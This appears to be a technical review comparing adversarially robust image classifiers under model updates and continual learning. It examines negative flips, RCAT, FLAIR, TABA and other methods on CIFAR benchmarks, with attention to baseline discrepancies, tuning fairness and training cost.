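An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail on images it used to get right. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues count these failures in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. A negative flip is an image that the old model classifies correctly and the updated model misclassifies. A robustness negative flip is an image for which an attack on the old model fails but a new attack, computed against the updated model, succeeds.

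Averages hide flips because gains on other images cancel them out:

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\text{share of images gained}-\text{share of images lost}.$$

In one CIFAR-10 update, robust accuracy rose 0.90 points, from 58.45% to 59.35%. The new model lost robustness on 126 of the 2,000 test images (6.30%), so it must have gained robustness on 144 (7.20%). Across seven published robust models, replacing one with a more robust one caused a loss of robustness on about 2% to 6% of the images.

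Some of these flips may come from the attack itself. Angioni and colleagues used one attack with 50 steps, which could by chance miss an adversarial image for the old model and find one for the new one. Attacking the same model twice from different starting points would show how often this happens.

Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the better new model $f_{\text{src}}$ and fine-tunes it with

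$$\gamma L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{src}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb 1\big[f_{\text{old}}\text{ is right on }x'\big]\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is an adversarial image, $D$ is half the squared distance between logits, and the three weights add up to 1. The last term copies the old model only where it resists the attack. Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with positive-congruent training (PCT), an older method that distils on clean images, and with an adversarial version of it (PCAT). The table gives average changes over ten CIFAR-10 updates, in points, compared with simply installing the new model:

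| Measure | PCT | PCAT | RCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | +4.62 | +2.59 | +1.62 |
| Robust accuracy | −15.14 | −4.38 | −0.29 |
| Negative flips | −1.58 | −1.12 | −1.00 |
| Robustness negative flips | +11.05 | +2.16 | −0.18 |

RCAT was the only one of the three that improved clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, but it hardly reduced robustness flips. The average reduction was 0.18 points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.5 points for a single update, and these flips increased in three of the ten updates.

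### What carries over to new classes

A learner that still has its training images can recompute an old attack on them, so it needs no replay memory. It loses this advantage when it has only 25 stored images of each old class, because recomputing an attack on those images does not replace the missing ones. With ten epochs per attack, clean accuracy in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments stayed above 80% even without replay, while adversarially trained ER with 200 stored images ended at 28.18% in the class-incremental setting. The networks differ in size, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the missing images.

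AIR's substitutes, which are noisy and blended versions of the current images, have the same limitation. They cover all ten classes when only the attack changes, but if the classes arrived in sequence, substitutes made while training on birds and cats would include no aeroplanes. R-LwF-MC also distils only on new classes, and it kept little robustness on Split-CIFAR-10.

ALR needs no labels, so it could be added to a class-incremental learner. However, its bound assumes that the images come from one distribution and does not limit the loss on classes that are no longer in the training data. The closely related TRADES penalty did poorly with ER when the model had to compare classes from different tasks. A fair test would combine ALR with logit calibration, so that new images do not suppress the old classes.

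Counting flips carries over most easily. For each test image of an old class, a researcher can check whether the model's answer was right just after it learned the class and whether it is right at the end, both with and without an attack, and count the images where this changed. Some flips are unavoidable when the number of possible answers grows from two to ten. Repeating the count with the task label given to the model would separate images that it now assigns to another task from those that it confuses with another class in the same task.

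## How the methods compare

Cho and colleagues trained 15 methods under nearly the same conditions, with a ResNet-18, 2,000 stored images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. FLAIR kept the most clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. It was also more robust than every other method except FLAIR+, a version of FLAIR with stronger augmentation.

| Method, all with adversarial training | Split-CIFAR-10: clean | Split-CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | Split-CIFAR-100: clean | Split-CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
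|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73% | 23.86% | 19.32% | 7.20% |
| TRADES | 40.29% | 22.03% | 17.76% | 8.68% |
| I-AdaAD | 52.06% | 27.10% | 20.19% | 7.66% |
| ER | 52.03% | 23.85% | 18.09% | 6.82% |
| ER-ACE | 62.93% | 19.57% | 31.87% | 6.74% |
| DER++ | 27.75% | 16.02% | 19.78% | 6.95% |
| iCaRL | 57.78% | 25.87% | 36.47% | 8.20% |
| LUCIR | 62.90% | 26.12% | 23.88% | 7.74% |
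| TABA | 59.94% | 24.18% | 28.44% | 7.16% |
| FLAIR | 63.81% | 27.65% | 38.66% | 13.45% |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29% | 30.06% | 38.04% | 14.43% |

(LUCIR distils the previous model's internal features and uses a margin loss to keep stored images of old classes apart from the new classes. Plain adversarial training and TRADES also train on the stored images here.)

FLAIR and FLAIR+ are the only methods that no other method beats on both clean accuracy and robustness. On Split-CIFAR-10, FLAIR leads LUCIR by only 0.91 points of clean accuracy and 1.53 points under AutoAttack. Four repeated runs of FLAIR without a memory differed by up to 1.01 points in clean accuracy, so the clean lead could be due to chance. The lead is much clearer on Split-CIFAR-100, where FLAIR is 2.19 points ahead of iCaRL, the next best on clean images, and 4.77 points ahead of TRADES, the next best under AutoAttack.

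### The same augmentation for every method

FLAIR+ has an advantage in that table because the other methods did not use its stronger augmentation, which makes random changes to the colours and shapes in the training images. Cho and colleagues also gave this augmentation to the other methods:

| Method, with stronger augmentation | Split-CIFAR-10: clean | Split-CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | Split-CIFAR-100: clean | Split-CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
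|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.83% | 27.54% | 23.44% | 8.74% |
| iCaRL | 55.44% | 26.55% | 34.75% | 13.61% |
| LUCIR | 61.54% | 29.81% | 29.02% | 10.66% |
| TABA | 59.98% | 24.97% | 33.04% | 8.30% |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29% | 30.06% | 38.04% | 14.43% |

The FLAIR+ paper concludes that FLAIR+ consistently outperforms the augmented baselines, but on Split-CIFAR-10 it ties with LUCIR, which is 0.25 points better on clean images and 0.25 points worse under AutoAttack.

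The two methods have similar averages, but the published forgetting scores imply that augmented LUCIR was more robust just after learning each pair of classes, averaging about 76% accuracy under PGD-20 compared with 43% for FLAIR+. If both methods learned the last pair about as well as the others, LUCIR later fell to about 20% on the four older pairs and FLAIR+ to about 31%. FLAIR+ is therefore the better choice if robustness on old classes matters most.

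On Split-CIFAR-100, augmentation raises iCaRL's AutoAttack accuracy from 8.20% to 13.61%, slightly above FLAIR without augmentation. When both methods use augmentation, FLAIR's lead over iCaRL in AutoAttack accuracy shrinks from 5.25 points to 0.82, though augmented FLAIR (FLAIR+) still leads by 3.29 points in clean accuracy. Augmentation alone can therefore provide most of FLAIR's apparent robustness advantage over iCaRL on this dataset. On Split-SVHN, FLAIR+ stays well ahead, with 83.83% clean accuracy and 40.10% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 81.37% and 33.16% for augmented TABA.

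### Other memory sizes and a smaller network

The ranking on Split-CIFAR-10 also depends on the memory and the network. For each of Cho and colleagues' other experiments, this table lists the methods that no other method beat on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, with the figures in that order. Of these methods, only FLAIR+ uses the stronger augmentation.

| Network and memory | Split-CIFAR-10 | Split-CIFAR-100 |
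|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no stored images | FLAIR+ (44.22% / 20.46%) | FLAIR+ (29.47% / 10.20%) |
| ResNet-18, 500 images | TABA (53.83% / 21.09%), iCaRL (52.53% / 23.26%), FLAIR (52.33% / 24.11%), FLAIR+ (50.80% / 24.74%) | FLAIR+ (35.26% / 12.52%) |
| MobileNetV2, 2,000 images | ER-ACE (62.76% / 18.14%), FLAIR (59.60% / 27.32%), FLAIR+ (56.82% / 28.07%), LUCIR (56.05% / 29.00%) | FLAIR (32.64% / 11.92%), FLAIR+ (30.87% / 12.26%) |

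The Split-CIFAR-100 rows include only FLAIR and FLAIR+. On Split-CIFAR-10 with a memory of 500 images, iCaRL nearly matches FLAIR, and LUCIR is the most robust method with MobileNetV2. FLAIR's advantage is therefore more reliable with ten tasks and 100 classes than with five tasks and ten classes.

### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Cho and colleagues did not include learners trained without adversarial attacks, so their results show which robust learner is most accurate but not how much clean accuracy each one lost. *VanillaBench* (2026) makes this comparison for networks trained on all classes at once. It compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture, and still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

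Two continual-learning studies allow a similar comparison on Split-CIFAR-10. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, TABA's final clean accuracy was 1.20 points below that of ordinary iCaRL. This was the smallest loss in clean accuracy among the methods here that have both a clean baseline and an AutoAttack result.

Mi and colleagues added logit calibration and image selection to TRADES. With 200 stored images, clean accuracy ended 5.46 points below that of ordinary ER. With 5,120 images and standard adversarial training, their method reached 64.34% clean accuracy, 19 points below ordinary ER. A small gap is easier to achieve with a small memory, because ordinary ER has already lost much of its clean accuracy to forgetting.

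FLAIR's clean accuracy of 63.81% is 3.36 points below what Bai and colleagues report for ordinary iCaRL with the same number of stored images. FLAIR's AutoAttack accuracy is 7.91 points higher than TABA's published figure. Since these results come from different studies, they give only a rough idea of how much clean accuracy FLAIR loses.

### An indirect comparison on Split-CIFAR-100

Neither Cho's group nor Mi's tested the other's method. Both used a ResNet-18, ten tasks, the same perturbation limit and memories of 500 and 2,000 images on Split-CIFAR-100, so their common baselines can show whether the results are comparable. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

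| Method | Study | 500 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER with adversarial training | Cho and colleagues | 10.95% / 5.27% | 18.09% / 6.82% |
| ER with adversarial training | Mi and colleagues | 11.94% / 5.54% | 18.77% / 7.01% |
| TRADES | Cho and colleagues | 11.31% / 6.21% | 17.76% / 8.68% |
| TRADES | Mi and colleagues | 7.59% / 5.11% | 9.50% / 5.01% |
| Calibration and selection, with adversarial training | Mi and colleagues | 24.14% / 6.68% | 31.93% / 9.16% |
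| Calibration and selection, with TRADES | Mi and colleagues | 23.24% / 7.50% | 28.73% / 11.02% |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | Cho and colleagues | 32.14% / 6.86% | 36.47% / 8.20% |
| FLAIR | Cho and colleagues | 35.21% / 10.48% | 38.66% / 13.45% |

The ER baselines differ by at most one point in all four comparisons. With 2,000 stored images, FLAIR is 6.73 points more accurate on clean images than calibration and selection with standard adversarial training, and 4.29 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Both gaps are several times larger than the difference between the baselines. With 500 images, FLAIR's lead in clean accuracy is 11.07 points.

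FLAIR also leads the version with TRADES, but that comparison is less certain because the TRADES baselines differ. With 2,000 images, calibration and selection raised TRADES's clean accuracy by 19.23 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.01 points. If the method added as much to the stronger TRADES baseline of Cho and colleagues, it would reach about 37.0% clean accuracy and 14.7% under AutoAttack, roughly level with FLAIR. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since part of the measured gain may come from fixing whatever went wrong in the weaker baseline.

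FLAIR's lead is more credible on Split-Tiny-ImageNet, a sequence of ten tasks with 20 classes each, because the two TRADES baselines are close to each other. Cho and colleagues report 6.09% clean accuracy and 2.47% accuracy under AutoAttack with 2,000 stored images. Mi and colleagues report 7.24% and 2.21% with 5,120 in their *Supplementary Materials*, and calibration and selection raised these to 10.95% and 2.79%. FLAIR reached 28.11% and 6.49% with less than half as many stored images as Mi and colleagues used.

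The two groups used different memory sizes on Split-CIFAR-10, so their results cannot be compared directly. FLAIR without stored images came close to the result of calibration and selection with 200 stored images.

### Why the TRADES baselines disagree

Both groups gave the TRADES penalty a weight of 6, so the weight cannot explain the difference. TRADES can also benefit from a larger memory at this weight. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on Split-CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy rose from 18.26% without a memory to 23.00% with 500 images and 40.29% with 2,000. Mi and colleagues reported only 20.36% on the same dataset with 5,120 images. Chance is an unlikely explanation on Split-CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation of Mi and colleagues' clean accuracy was at most 0.24 percentage points.

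On Split-CIFAR-100, Cho and colleagues used a higher initial learning rate (0.5 instead of 0.1) and twice as many epochs per task. But on Split-CIFAR-10 both groups started at 0.1 and trained for 50 epochs, and the results still disagreed. Some other difference must therefore matter:

- Mi and colleagues used batches of 32 images, and Cho and colleagues used 64.
- Mi and colleagues drew a separate batch of stored images at each step. For TRADES, Cho and colleagues merged the stored images into the new training set.
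- Mi and colleagues chose stored images at random for their TRADES baseline, while Cho and colleagues chose images close to the average of their class.
- The two groups write the Kullback–Leibler divergence in opposite directions, which changes the penalty if their code does the same.

Batch size is a plausible cause, because Li and colleagues found that TRADES became less stable with smaller batches. Changing only the batch size in one of the two set-ups would test this.

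### Tuning and repeated runs

Cho and colleagues say they tried the values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for every method's settings and reported the best results. FLAIR's weights of 0.5 and 2 are on that list, but they also list a weight of 6 for TRADES, a value of 0.3 for LUCIR and a value of 0.1 for DER++, which are not. They may have taken these values from earlier work, in which case FLAIR was tuned more than some of its competitors.

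In Cho and colleagues' comparison, DER++ is the baseline whose result is most likely to be unfairly low, so its low rank there is weak evidence about the method. Its clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10 was 27.75% with 2,000 stored images, about half that of ER. Mi and colleagues obtained 45.43% with only 200 images, and DER++ beat ER both in their experiments and in those of Kwon and Kim. Cho's and Mi's groups both used a learning rate of 0.03 for DER++, so something else in the training probably caused the difference.

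Over Mi and colleagues' three runs on Split-CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, the standard deviations for calibration and selection were at most 0.07 points with standard adversarial training, but with TRADES they were 1.79 points on clean images and 0.66 points under AutoAttack. Cho and colleagues published repeated runs only for FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR-10 without a memory. Differences of about a point are therefore too small to rank the methods with a memory.

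### Reimplementing TABA

Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of TABA because Bai and colleagues had not released code. The results on Split-CIFAR-10 differ widely, even for the iCaRL baseline:

| Method, 2,000 stored images | Result from | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL with adversarial training | Bai and colleagues | 60.36% | 16.71% |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | Cho and colleagues | 57.78% | 25.87% |
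| TABA, $\lambda$ between 0.45 and 0.55 | Bai and colleagues | 65.97% | 19.74% |
| TABA, $\lambda=0.5$ | Cho and colleagues | 40.48% | 18.45% |
| TABA, $\lambda=0$ | Cho and colleagues | 59.94% | 24.18% |

In each blend, $\lambda$ is the old image's share. Cho and colleagues got the best results at $\lambda=0$ and used that version in their main comparison. Under the original formula, however, a blend with $\lambda=0$ contains only the new image. That version therefore adds extra copies of difficult new images rather than mixing old and new ones, which was the idea behind TABA.

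At $\lambda=0.5$, blending lowered clean accuracy by 17 points in the reimplementation, whereas Bai and colleagues reported a gain of more than five points. Without the original code, it is hard to tell whether the method or the reimplementation failed. If the original figures are right, TABA keeps more clean accuracy than FLAIR, and no other method beats it on both clean accuracy and robustness. Its CIFAR-100 results cannot resolve this, because Bai and colleagues divided that dataset into five tasks instead of ten.

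### Independent tests

No independent group appears to have trained FLAIR and the method of Mi and colleagues under the same conditions. Kim and Lee come closest to an outside test of the ranking, having trained TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR-100. However, they published only success rates for attacks made with earlier versions of each model, and no clean or AutoAttack accuracies to compare with the original ones.

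Neither group's comparisons include Kwon and Kim's External Adversarial Training, and it cannot be ranked without AutoAttack results. Krukowski and colleagues tested their method, SHIELD, under a competitor's protocol, which varies the attacks on CIFAR-100 while keeping the classes fixed. SHIELD was more accurate than AIR and the other baselines under both FGSM and PGD. However, it used a modified network with fewer layers, and the test did not measure how well it learns new classes without a task label.

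*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that the most consistent gains came from one of its three additions, which trains the model to resist small perturbations within a task. These results come from text tasks, so they cannot confirm or change the ranking of the image classifiers.

### Larger networks and other perturbation limits

The comparisons between FLAIR and its competitors use a ResNet-18 or the smaller MobileNetV2. *VanillaBench* covers networks as large as WideResNet-70-16. The robust CIFAR-10 models it tests at 8/255 have 82% to 94% clean accuracy and 27% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack. FLAIR's 27.65% is at the bottom of the AutoAttack range, and its clean accuracy is far below 82%. Those models had every class from the start and some were much larger, so the gap does not show how a larger network would affect a continual learner. A larger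 network might benefit all the methods equally, or it might overfit more to the stored images, which would favour methods that rely less on them.

The ranking is also based on a single perturbation limit. Training against weaker perturbations usually reduces clean accuracy less, so each method could produce a range of results, but the tables show only one. FLAIR and FLAIR+ illustrate this trade-off on Split-CIFAR-10, where one is more accurate and the other more robust. A better comparison would train each method at several limits, test all the models at 8/255 and check which method has the highest robust accuracy at a given clean accuracy.

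### Training cost

Mi and colleagues measured training time on one RTX 3090 graphics card, using Split-CIFAR-10, 200 stored images and batches of 32:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without replay | 350 | 2,520 MB |
| ER with adversarial training | 356 | 2,724 MB |
| The same with calibration and selection | 358 | 2,758 MB |
| ER with TRADES | 438 | 2,710 MB |
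| The same with calibration and selection | 439 | 2,773 MB |
| Joint adversarial training | 1,787 | 2,524 MB |

Calibration and selection add almost no training time. Five tasks of 50 epochs each take about 25 hours with standard adversarial training and 30 with TRADES. Replay also seems to add very little time, although each step processes stored images as well as new ones. Batches of 32 probably leave the graphics card partly idle, so replay might add more time with larger batches.

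Cho and colleagues used the same type of card but did not publish training times. Like TRADES, FLAIR makes an extra pass through the current model with clean images. It also passes clean and perturbed images through the saved model, so it probably takes slightly longer than TRADES, which took 23% longer than standard adversarial training.

Joint training for 50 epochs also takes about 25 hours, since each epoch covers five times as many images. A continual learner saves time only if the alternative is to retrain whenever new classes arrive. Retraining for 50 epochs on all the classes so far after each of the five tasks would take about 75 hours, three times as long. If the old images are still available, retraining would reach 79.33% clean accuracy and 50.93% under PGD-20, well above any continual learner compared here.
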